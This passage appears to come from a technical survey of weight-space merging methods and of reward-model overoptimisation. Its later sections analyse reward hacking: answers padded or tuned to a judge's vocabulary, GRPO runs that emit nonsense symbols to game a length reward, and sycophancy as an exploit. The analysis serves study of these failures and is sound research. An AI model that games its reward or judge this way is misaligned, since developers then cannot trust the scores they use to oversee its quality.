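Rame and colleagues instead measured the area left uncovered, so lower scores are better. Their soup scored slightly worse on news summaries than a set of models each trained on a different weighting of the two rewards (0.367 against 0.340), but slightly better on Reddit summaries (1.176 against 1.186). The soup needed only two training runs.

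### When the best compromise lies off the line

A blend of two models always lies on the straight line between them in weight space. A small example shows when this is good enough. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and each preference has a loss that rises with the square of the distance from its own best point:

L₁ = x² + 4y²

L₂ = 4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The loss for the first preference is lowest at (0, 0), and the loss for the second is lowest at (1, 1). The curvatures, 1 and 4, determine how quickly each loss rises along x and y. The first preference depends mainly on y and the second mainly on x.

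| Model | Loss on first preference | Loss on second preference |
|---|---|---|
| First expert, (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Halfway blend, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Off the line, (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second expert, (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |

The halfway blend moves both weights to the middle. The model at (0.8, 0.2), which no blending ratio can produce, keeps y close to the best value for the first preference and x close to the best value for the second, so it does 36 per cent better on both than the halfway blend.

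The halfway blend still passes the connectivity test, because its loss on each preference is half the experts' average of 2.5. A front above the straight line between two experts therefore doesn't show that their blends are the best compromises. The comparison with models trained on weighted rewards is better evidence, because that training isn't limited to blends of the experts.

If the second preference's curvature is c times the first's in every direction, the best compromises do lie on the line. With a weight of w on the first loss, the best blend gives the first expert a coefficient of

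λ₁ = w / (w + (1 − w) × c)

When c = 1, the best λ₁ equals w, so the user's preference can be used directly as the coefficient. When c = 4, the best λ₁ for equal weights is 0.2. Varying the coefficient still reaches all the best compromises, but setting it to 0.5 no longer gives the one that suits equal weights. Trying several settings on sample prompts would correct this.

Rame and colleagues prove that blending is approximately optimal for quadratic rewards whose curvatures share the same axes. The example above meets this condition, so their approximation allows a gap of this size. Real reward functions vary along billions of directions and have no simple formula, so the size of the gap has to be measured experimentally.

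### Training models for blending

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, keep the blending step but train each expert on a mixture of rewards in which one dominates, rather than on a single reward. They call these experts backbone models. With two rewards and a dominant share of β = 0.7, the first backbone learns from 0.7 r₁ + 0.3 r₂ and the second from 0.3 r₁ + 0.7 r₂.

In the example above, these mixtures move the two models to about (0.63, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.37). Their midpoint, (0.77, 0.23), has a loss of 0.805 on each preference, compared with 0.8 for the best compromise and 1.25 for the ordinary blend. Xie and colleagues give a similar example in which the true optimum is (2, −0.6), an ordinary blend gives (2, 0), and a blend of backbones gives about (2, −0.58).

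The user's preference can no longer serve directly as the coefficients, because each backbone already contains some of both rewards. Xie and colleagues choose the coefficients so that the blended mixtures add up to the requested one. For a preference of 60 to 40 with β = 0.7, this means solving

0.7 λ₁ + 0.3 λ₂ = 0.6, where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

which gives λ₁ = 0.75 and λ₂ = 0.25. With more rewards, the same calculation becomes λ = B⁻¹μ, where μ lists the preference weights and each column of the matrix B lists one backbone's mixture. The step matters in practice. When Xie and colleagues used the preference weights directly as coefficients, one of three question-answering trade-offs came out worse than with an ordinary rewarded soup.

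Backbones help users who want a compromise between preferences, but they can give worse results for users who want only one. For a user who cares only about the first preference, the formula gives λ₁ = 1.75 and λ₂ = −0.75, so the blend overshoots the first backbone. In the two-weight example, this blend has a loss of 0.23 on the first preference, while a model trained on that preference alone has a loss of 0.

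Xie and colleagues tested the method on question answering with T5-large, an older Google model, and on assistant replies and Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B. They chose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after running a fifth of the training with each value. Higher values are better for both measures in the table. Hypervolume depends on the scale of each reward model, so it is comparable only within a row.

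| Trade-off | Hypervolume, rewarded soup | Hypervolume, Bone Soup | Controllability, rewarded soup | Controllability, Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful or harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Helpful or humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faithful or preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factual or relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete or relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
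| Factual or complete | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Bone Soup had a larger hypervolume than ordinary rewarded soups on all six trade-offs, but its controllability score was higher on only one and lower on two. The published scores appear to be the share of pairs of settings that produce rewards in the right order. Eleven settings form 55 pairs, and scores such as 0.84, 0.93 and 0.98 correspond to 46, 51 and 54 of them. If so, a score of 1.00 means that changing the setting always moved the rewards in the intended direction, though possibly by very little. Ordinary rewarded soups already did this almost perfectly on five of the six trade-offs, so Bone Soup's main benefit is better compromises rather than more reliable control.

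Part of the hypervolume gain may come from a step after blending, in which Xie and colleagues move the model 10 to 50 per cent further from its starting weights, choosing the distance on validation data. They describe this step as part of their method and do not say whether they also applied it to the rewarded soups. The evaluations rely on reward models and GPT-4, with no human judges.

Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes the desired rewards into the prompt, had a higher hypervolume than Bone Soup on the summary task (1.23 vs. 1.12). But only six of its eleven settings were on the Pareto front, and its controllability score was 0.82.

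### Training every blend at once

Bone Soup trains only a few mixtures, with no guarantee that the models between them will be good. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, also train the models in between. They keep one set of weights per reward. At each training step, they draw a random preference, blend the sets in those proportions, and have the blended model answer a prompt. They score the answer by weighting the rewards in the same proportions, then use the gradient to update all the sets together. This trains each set to work well in blends, which an ordinary rewarded soup does not do.

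The same mechanism can also make the KL penalty adjustable, because blending in some of the original model's weights keeps the result closer to that model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues give an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The first reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.75, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0.75. A user who weights the two rewards equally should get the third answer, which averages 0.75, while the others average 0.5. But an expert trained only on the first reward always gives the first answer, and one trained only on the second always gives the second. Wang and colleagues prove that mixing the two experts' output scores cannot recover the third answer. They also show in an experiment that a rewarded soup fails to recover it, while joint training succeeds.

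If two experts are instead trained to the exact optimum for a reward minus a KL penalty, mixing their logits gives exactly the right model for any preference. Each expert's logits then equal the original model's logits plus a multiple of its reward, up to a constant, so mixing the logits mixes the rewards. Suppose the original model gives the three answers equal probability and the multiple is 10. Each expert then gives the third answer a probability of about 8 per cent, and averaging their logits raises it to 86 per cent.

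Combining experts starts to go wrong when they push an answer's probability so close to zero that small training errors outweigh the remaining signal. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss, which grows as the experts' answers overlap less. Training each expert harder on its single reward can therefore improve the expert but worsen the blend. The proof covers only mixing logits, so it can guide weight blending but doesn't guarantee the same result there. Mixing logits also requires running every expert for each token, whereas blending weights is done once and leaves a single model to run.

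The experiments used summaries of news articles. One reward model scored whether the article supports the summary and tended to favour short summaries. The other two rewards, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary and a model of summary quality, favoured longer ones. The jointly trained blends largely beat the rewarded soup on both rewards at once. In a test with all three rewards, joint training did better when the preference was split between rewards, while the soup did better when the preference was entirely for one, as expected from specialists.

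Wang and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries of 2,000 articles for brevity and quality. Joint training of all the weights had a win rate 4.9 points higher than the rewarded soup's. A version that keeps separate copies of only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, beat the soup by 9.5 points and needed a fifth as much extra memory as training all the weights.

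The same experiments included a model that received the preference weights in its prompt. With 60 million parameters, it produced nearly the same summaries regardless of those weights, but it responded to them much better with 770 million. Most of the experiments used models with 220 million parameters, and the largest had three billion, so prompting may compare more favourably in today's far larger models.

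### More experts and different averages

Li and colleagues add experts along the front. They take existing models, each trained for one preference, and compress the changes from that training into LoRA adapters. They then merge these into further adapters for particular compromises, strengthening changes useful to several preferences and suppressing those that conflict.

The two-weight example shows why extra experts help. With a third expert at (0.8, 0.2), the dial can move along two short lines instead of one long one. Halfway along the first, at (0.4, 0.1), the loss is 0.2 on the first preference and 2.25 on the second. On the direct line between the original experts, a model with the same loss on the first preference has a loss of 3.2 on the second.

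Small networks called routers then set how much each adapter contributes at each token. In one example, the helpful adapter contributed most to the opening words of a reply about a friend's heavy make-up, and the harmless and humorous adapters contributed more later. The system's effective weights therefore change within an answer, so the finished system is not a single point in weight space.

The system's routers are trained with PPO, although Li and colleagues advertise it as needing no model training. The adapters need none if trained single-preference models already exist. On seven two-preference tests, the system beat rewarded soups at every setting, with or without routers. It beat Rewards-in-Context on five of the seven. An extra adapter improved results near its own preference, but the benefit shrank quickly away from it. A router closed much of the remaining gap with far fewer parameters.

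Another response is to replace the plain average with a better one. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *From Parameter to Representation*, leave the merged weights alone and correct the network's final internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes its output. For each task, they find the matrix that best maps the merged model's internal states onto those of the task's own expert. A formula gives the answer directly, with no search. To serve a preference, they combine the task matrices:

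W = (p₁W₁C₁ + p₂W₂C₂ + …) × (p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …)⁻¹

Here p₁ and p₂ are the preference weights, W₁ and W₂ are the corrections for single tasks, and C₁ and C₂ describe how the merged model's internal states vary on each task. If the C matrices are identical, the formula reduces to a plain weighted average. Otherwise, each correction has more influence in the directions where its task's data vary most. The best compromise in the two-weight example has the same form, with curvatures in place of the C matrices, so a plain average does not give it.

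Wu and colleagues tested the formula on eight image-classification tasks. When one task had half the total weight, plain averaging kept 97.1 per cent of the expert's accuracy on that task, and the formula kept 96.0. On the other seven, plain averaging kept 87.7 per cent and the formula kept 92.6. Preparing the corrections took 0.056 GPU hours, about 1/36 as many as the training-based method they compared it with. They did not test language models, which generate one token at a time, so a small error early in an answer can affect everything that follows.

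### Scaling a behaviour without a search

Weight arithmetic provides an even simpler dial. Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2022, subtract a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version. The difference, called a task vector, gives the direction in which training moved the model. Adding a multiple of it to the base model gives

θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A value of 0.5 applies half the change from fine-tuning, 1.5 applies one and a half times as much, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour. Researchers have used negative values to make models unlearn things. The extra push in Bone Soup corresponds to an α between 1.1 and 1.5.

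The method doesn't use a reward model unless the developer chooses α with one. It needs a fine-tuned model that already shows the behaviour, and it can only strengthen or weaken what fine-tuning changed. If the fine-tuned model is both briefer and ruder than the base model, adjusting α changes both qualities together. A search guided by a reward model can at least penalise the rudeness.

Rewarded soups are a special case of the same arithmetic. If we add λ times one expert's task vector and 1 − λ times another's to the base model, the base weights cancel out and leave λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂. Letting the two multiples vary independently also lets us control how far the model departs from the base overall.

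### Blending the verbose and concise models

Feng and colleagues suggest interpolating between the swarm's finished verbose and concise models, but did not test this. The experiments on rewarded soups make the idea plausible, since both models would come from the same base model. But the experts in those experiments were trained with reinforcement learning, and a swarm search can move its particles beyond the original experts, where blends may behave differently.

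The two models come from the same ten experts, so the line between them lies within the nine-dimensional space that the search explores. A separate search for a medium setting could therefore reach every blend on that line, as well as compromises off it. If the two objectives have very different curvatures, the better compromises may be off the line, as in the two-weight example.

An equally weighted sum of the two scorers ignores length, so the best halfway model by that measure is the one with the highest general score. In the published results, the search for general quality reached 0.621 on the test prompts, which gives a target for the halfway blend. A blend that scored about as well would show that blending loses little at the halfway point.

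A fuller test would measure general quality and answer length at eleven settings. On the 550 test prompts, this would take 6,050 answers, about 3 per cent of one full-length search. Quality might dip at the middle settings, in which case a developer could add the blends to the starting pool of another search, since Feng and colleagues note that the results of one search can feed into the next. Length might also barely change over most of the range and then jump, which would be easy to fix by relabelling the settings.

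## When the score rises and quality does not

The evidence that the swarm search can steer answer length is that the scores it was maximising rose. Scores can also rise because the search overfits to its 200 prompts or over-optimises the reward model. Testing on held-out prompts can reveal the first problem but not the second.

### Luck on the search prompts

Suppose 1,000 candidate models are equally good, and each model's scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2. A model's average over 200 prompts then has a standard error of 0.2 / √200 ≈ 0.014, which is the typical gap between that average and its true value, the average over unlimited prompts. If the candidates' sampling errors are independent, the highest of the 1,000 averages will be about 3.24 standard errors too high. The search picks that candidate and so overestimates its average score by about 0.046.

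This selection effect grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equal, independent candidates | Expected luck of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.069 |

The last row is relevant to Model Swarms, which scores up to 1,020 models per run and uses up to 1,000 runs per objective. An expert that Feng and colleagues report may therefore be the highest-scoring of about a million models.

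The true effect should be well below 0.069, partly because all candidates answer the same prompts. If some prompts get low scores whichever model answers, they lower every candidate's average equally and don't affect which one wins. If this shared component makes up half of the variance, the boost that the best of 1,000 candidates gets from luck falls from 0.046 to 0.032.

Particles in the same swarm also end up with similar weights and probably give many similar answers, so a thousand of them may offer no more independent chances of a lucky score than fifty unrelated candidates would. With fifty, the expected luck is 0.032 without the shared component and 0.022 with it.

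Real differences in quality reduce the effect further, because the search then selects partly on merit. If the candidates' true averages also have a standard deviation of 0.014, the winner of 1,000 will appear about 0.065 better than the typical candidate, and half of that lead will be due to luck.

### The gap between validation and test scores

The drop in score from the 200 validation prompts to the 550 test prompts gives a rough measure of the selection effect. Some of the drop has other causes, since the test prompts come partly from a different collection and may be harder. Uniform averaging helps separate these causes because it doesn't use the scores, so selection cannot affect its drop.

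The table shows how far each method's score fell from validation to test. A negative number means that the score rose.

| Method | General | Verbose | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Model Swarms | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| DPO | 0.010 | −0.001 | 0.012 |
| PPO | 0.054 | −0.023 | 0.009 |

Model Swarms fell by 0.012, 0.007 and 0.002 more than uniform averaging did. With a standard deviation of 0.2, chance would typically move one model's drop by about 0.017, so these differences are too small to establish a selection effect, though they suggest that any such effect was far below 0.069.

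PPO's drop of 0.054 on the general scorer is weak evidence that PPO overfits more than the swarm search does, because it is one bad result out of three. The drop looks like overfitting, since PPO trained directly on the 200 prompts and could adjust far more numbers than the swarm search, which by the span argument can move in at most nine directions. But when PPO trained for verbosity, it scored higher on the test prompts than on the validation prompts, and its average drop over the three scorers was about the same as uniform averaging's.

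The selection effect is clearer on the benchmarks. Each answer is usually right or wrong, so scores have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and averages over 200 questions are much noisier than averages of reward-model scores. On eight of the paper's nine benchmarks (all but Knowledge Crosswords), the swarm's score fell by an average of 0.040 from validation to test, compared with 0.004 for uniform averaging. The 0.036 difference probably arose mostly because the search selected models that got lucky on the validation questions.

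This affects any figure taken from the validation prompts, including the headline 14.6 per cent improvement in controllability. It does not inflate the published test scores, because the test prompts did not influence the choice of expert.

### Errors that hold on every prompt

A small gap between validation and test scores does not rule out a faulty reward model. Suppose the reward model adds 0.05 to any answer that ends with a confident summary, correct or not. If the search finds weights that produce such endings, scores will rise by 0.05 on the search prompts, the test prompts and anything users ask later.

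*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic prompt rewrite that raised a judge model's approval rate for a system's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The rewrite changed only the prompt, but a search over weights could find the same shortcut.

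Detecting such failures requires a second measure of quality that the search does not optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human labellers, because the number of human labels they needed would have cost too much. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90 per cent of the labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

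As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The formula depends on the method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α sets the early gains, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors offset them. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers. The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

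| Answers per prompt, n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score always returns to its starting level at twice the distance d of its peak, or four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score declines more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

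Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference. A model with six billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

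They explain the curve with two forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional form, the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for favourable noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of each gain in proxy score is a gain in quality, as with the winner of the 1,000 candidates above. If this were the only effect, the gold score would fall short of the proxy but never decline.

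Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mainly from the extremal form. Optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold for them. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

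The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is also a reward model. It may share some errors with the proxies, and the curves don't show any difference between what it rewards and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's preferences between answers in place of the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

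True quality often rises and then falls, but this is not inevitable. Wahi summarises Khalaf and colleagues' (2025) analysis of best-of-n and similar methods, in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The damage from scoring errors depends on whether they favour behaviour that the search can reach. An error that adds the same constant to every score, for instance, is harmless however hard the search selects.

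The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) interprets the curve as the combined effect of particular exploits, including padding answers, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and inventing reasoning. These three matter for a search over weights because they are general behaviors that can raise the score on many different prompts.

### Does KL divergence work for a search over weights?

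Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could not reliably stop a weight-space search near the peak by measuring KL divergence and comparing it with these curves. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n had gone much further than reinforcement learning in both improving the gold score and damaging it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing it.

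Evolution strategies (ES) probably make many unaimed changes to a model's weights. Qiu and colleagues compared the weights before and after ES training on Countdown and found that, for most models, the changes were close in size to those of a random walk. Abdi and colleagues found that KL divergence rose steadily during ES training but showed no consistent trend under GRPO. Part of this contrast arose because their GRPO runs had a KL penalty and their ES runs did not. Hoy and colleagues avoided this mismatch by turning off GRPO's penalty.

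Another difficulty is that a swarm search has no single original model from which to measure the distance. The base model, the best starting expert and the uniform average are all reasonable reference points, and each would give a different distance. Feng and colleagues report none of these distances.

Distance from the original model is an incomplete guide to how vulnerable a method is to reward-model errors. Wahi derives a limit on how misleading a proxy can be at a given KL divergence, but also gives a counterexample showing that the method that moves furthest is not always the most vulnerable. An exploit may lie close to the original model, while a long move in another direction may meet no errors. A firmer result is that if one method can reach every model that another can, its worst possible error is at least as large. A search over blends of ten adapters therefore has no worse exploits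 available than a search over all the weights, though it may still find one that the wider search misses.

The type of error probably matters more than the distance. Suppose all answers are equally good, but each answer's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Best-of-1,000 returns an answer whose score is about 0.32 too high, and does so on every new prompt. Choosing the best of 1,000 models by their average scores over 200 prompts gains only 0.023 from the same errors, and that gain disappears on new prompts. A search over weights therefore gains little from random errors. But if the reward model gives every padded answer an extra 0.1, averaging does not reduce that error, and the search can gain the full 0.1.

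This argument predicts that weight-space search will mostly exploit a reward model's general biases. The prediction remains untested, because no one appears to have published a curve of gold score against proxy score for such a search. The closest experiments are in *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which uses evolutionary search to tune the singular values of trained adapters. The searches used two learned reward models. ArmoRM scored answers to prompts from HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers, and a smaller model from the OpenAssistant project scored answers to prompts about helpfulness and safety. *ESSA* reports that its method matches or beats GRPO applied to LoRA adapters. Evolutionary search can therefore compete with gradient training at raising a learned score, but a higher score from the model that guided the search does not show whether the answers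 improved as much.

A gold-score curve for Model Swarms would take little computation. Researchers could train a proxy on labels from a larger reward model, run the search against the proxy, and save the best expert after each iteration. Scoring 51 saved experts on 550 prompts would take 28,050 answers, about 14 per cent as many as one full-length run requires. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence. The same plot would be the natural way to compare them with a swarm search.

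### Evolution strategies and the conciseness reward

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, which means raising a reward through behaviour it was not meant to encourage. Their evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly. The reward compares an answer's length in characters with that of the shortest correct answer:

reward = −|length of answer − length of reference|

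For the prompt "Name one primary color", the reference answer is "Red". Any three characters get full marks because the formula doesn't measure correctness.

The team trained on only two prompts, a sum with the answer 8 and a question about penguins with the answer "No", and tested on eight others. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 iterations each time. ES scored 30 altered models per iteration, and GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt. The table gives averages on the test prompts, with the standard deviation between runs. The reward formula can't give a positive number, so the team must have rescaled the reported rewards.

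| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | KL penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | KL penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | KL penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | Noise scale 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
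| ES | Noise scale 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With little or no KL penalty, some GRPO runs produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. ES kept answering in words without any KL penalty. It also reached similar rewards at a lower KL divergence, and its results varied much less between runs.

The averages in the two GRPO rows with hacking seem to cover only the better-behaved runs, since Qiu and colleagues note that they included only models that did not hack the reward. That would explain why GRPO in the table seems to stay closer to the original model without a penalty than with one. A small penalty was enough to stop the hacking. With a penalty of 0.0167, GRPO's reward was within 0.01 of the best ES result, though its KL divergence was about twice as high.

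The two settings in the table include only eight runs, which limits the claim about ES. If ES hacked the reward in one run out of five, all eight runs would still be clean 17 per cent of the time. With two very short training prompts, there are also few ways for a run to go wrong.

The experiment also doesn't test the failure that Gao and colleagues measured. The formula measures length perfectly but ignores everything else. Nonsense of the right length scores the same as a correct answer of that length, so the score doesn't favor either, and a search may end at either. A learned reward model has errors that make some bad answers score higher than good ones. So although ES avoided nonsense in this experiment, it might not avoid nonsense that scores higher than a good answer.

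### Do exploits occupy narrow regions?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists hacking because it favours broad regions of good weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describe ES as climbing a reward averaged over noise in the weights, so weights that score well only without noise have a low average reward.

A model with one weight illustrates the idea. Let the noise have standard deviation σ. Weight values within 3σ of one point produce honest behaviour, which scores 0.9, and values within some distance of another point produce an exploit, which scores 1.0. All other values score 0.

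| Region | Score inside | Average under noise at its centre |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, within 3σ | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Narrow exploit, within 0.5σ | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Broad exploit, within 3σ | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A method that evaluates only single points ranks either exploit above honest behaviour. ES ranks the narrow exploit below honest behaviour, because noise moves the weight out of the exploit's region 62 per cent of the time, but it still ranks the broad exploit highest. The explanation therefore holds only if exploits are narrow, and Qiu and colleagues do not measure their width.

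Printing one particular meaningless symbol may well require finely adjusted weights, but a general bias probably does not. Many different settings of the weights make a model wordier, more confident or more agreeable. Gan and Isola's experiments with random noise also suggested that formats and styles are easy to find near a trained model's weights. If so, noise offers little protection against the errors that a search over weights is most likely to exploit.

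Either of two other factors could explain these results, even if exploits were as broad as honest solutions. The first is that during training, Qiu and colleagues scored each altered model on its most probable answer, while GRPO samples its answers at random. They point out that sampling at every token makes a model more likely to produce a symbol that earns a high reward by chance, which GRPO then reinforces. The second is that GRPO reached high rewards only with a high learning rate and a weak penalty, and this combination tended to break the model.

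A direct test would start with some GRPO models that print symbols and others that answer briefly in words. Researchers would add as much noise to their weights as ES uses, then measure the rewards again. If only the symbol-printing models lose their reward, their exploit is narrow. Researchers could also repeat the ES runs with less and less noise. If the explanation is right, hacking should eventually appear.

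Whatever the outcome, Model Swarms would not have the protection of averaging over noise, because it scores each particle only at its current position and returns the single highest-scoring position without checking nearby ones. Choosing the best of up to a million positions this way can select a narrow peak as easily as a broad one. Model Swarms has a different safeguard in blending, which confines the search to a small part of weight space and may exclude many strange behaviours.

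### When people judged the answers

Feng and colleagues asked people to judge some of the swarm's answers, but not those from the models steered by reward models. Thirteen researchers connected to the project named 16 topics that interested them, including electric vehicles, applying for a PhD and Asian food. Gemini-Pro, a language model from Google, wrote 50 prompts for each topic, 25 for the search and 25 for testing. The utility function was the average rating, from 1 to 10, that a related model, Gemini-Flash, gave the answers.

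On the test prompts, the average rating rose by 17.6 per cent, from 6.3 to 7.4. The same judge had guided the search, so this result is not an independent check, but the other two measures are. A separate automatic fact-checking tool gave scores 17.0 per cent higher on average. The annotators, who compared answers from before and after the search, preferred the later ones 70.8 per cent of the time.

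The fact-checking score rose on all 16 topics, though often only slightly. About a third of the total gain came from two topics, cartoons (0.50 to 0.72) and luxury cars (0.12 to 0.30). On three others, the score rose by 0.02.

The annotators' preference across 400 prompts is too strong to be chance. Win rates ranged from 44 per cent on electric vehicles to 96 per cent on legal AI and aircraft AI. Overall, Feng and colleagues report that the new answers were at least as good in 85 per cent of cases and worse in the rest.

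Across topics, the rise in the judge's ratings had almost no correlation with how often people preferred the new answers. The rating rose most on PhD applications, by 1.36 points, where people preferred the new answers 64 per cent of the time. It rose least on Asian food, by 0.92 points, where they preferred them 88 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence of a problem with the judge, because the ratings rose by similar amounts on every topic and averages over 25 prompts are noisy enough to explain most of the differences.

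On Gao and colleagues' curve, the swarm's experts ended at a point where quality was higher than at the start. The test can't show whether quality had already peaked and begun to fall, because people saw only answers from the beginning and the end. It also used a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show what happens when a swarm optimizes hard against a learned reward model.

The annotators knew their topics but were not neutral, because they were internal researchers who had chosen the topics themselves. Agreement between annotators was measured on only one topic, PhD applications, where three people judged the same answers and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). They were instructed to judge general quality in the broadest sense, to leave factual accuracy to the separate tool, and not to penalise answers that stopped mid-sentence.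 An answer that sounded better but was less accurate could therefore win.

The human comparison also lacks a simple baseline, the average of all ten initial experts. Annotators compared the swarm's experts only with models from before the search. On the general reward model, averaging gave most of the search's improvement over the best initial expert, so the annotators might have liked the averaged model just as well.

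## Making the score harder to exploit

A search over weights tends to exploit a reward model's general biases, such as higher scores for long answers. Developers can respond by improving the scorer or by limiting how far the search optimizes the score. Most tests of these remedies used reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and only a few used weight-space search.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

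Two reward models trained on the same comparisons share some errors but not others. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' weights, which removes many of the errors they don't share. Like rewarded soups, this method works only if networks with weights between those of two fine-tuned models also perform well.

The procedure starts from one fine-tuned language model with a newly trained output layer. Developers fine-tune several copies on the same preference data, varying the order of the examples, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training). Some copies can start from earlier points in the language model's fine-tuning. Averaging the copies' weights gives one reward model that takes no longer to run than a single copy.

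Ramé and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which a score is the sum of contributions from separate features of an answer. A feature affects the score only if the body of the network detects it and the output layer gives it weight. Suppose one of five reward models has learned to reward the word "certainly". Averaging the models' weights leaves the feature with a fifth of its strength in both the body and the output layer, so it keeps 1/5 × 1/5 = 4 per cent of its effect. Averaging the five scores instead would leave 20 per cent. A feature that all five models learned keeps its full effect either way.

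This account fits the results of an experiment in which the team deliberately swapped a quarter of the preference labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an average of scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries unlike the training data.

The team then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. A model trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. Averaging ten delayed the eventual decline in quality but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra reward models were less accurate. PaLM-L, a Google language model that had also supplied the preference labels, judged these comparisons. The win rate therefore shows that WARM captured PaLM-L's preferences better, and these may differ from readers' preferences.

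These tests used reinforcement learning, and others in the paper used best-of-n, so they don't show how much WARM would help a swarm search. WARM would be easy to add, since the search would still call one reward model per answer. But it would not remove a bias that all the averaged reward models share. Ramé and colleagues give the example of summary length. If every model relies on it, the average probably will too.

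### Combining the scores of several reward models

An ensemble keeps the reward models separate and combines their scores. In the invented example below, an exploitative answer gets undeservedly high scores from two of three reward models, and a padded answer gets them from all three. The last column shows the mean of the three scores minus their standard deviation, which penalises disagreement.

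| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Exploitative | 0.95, 0.70, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Padded | 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The mean and median rank the exploitative answer above the honest one, but the minimum and the disagreement penalty rank it last. All four rules rank the padded answer above the honest one, because the scorers give it similar scores that show no sign of an error.

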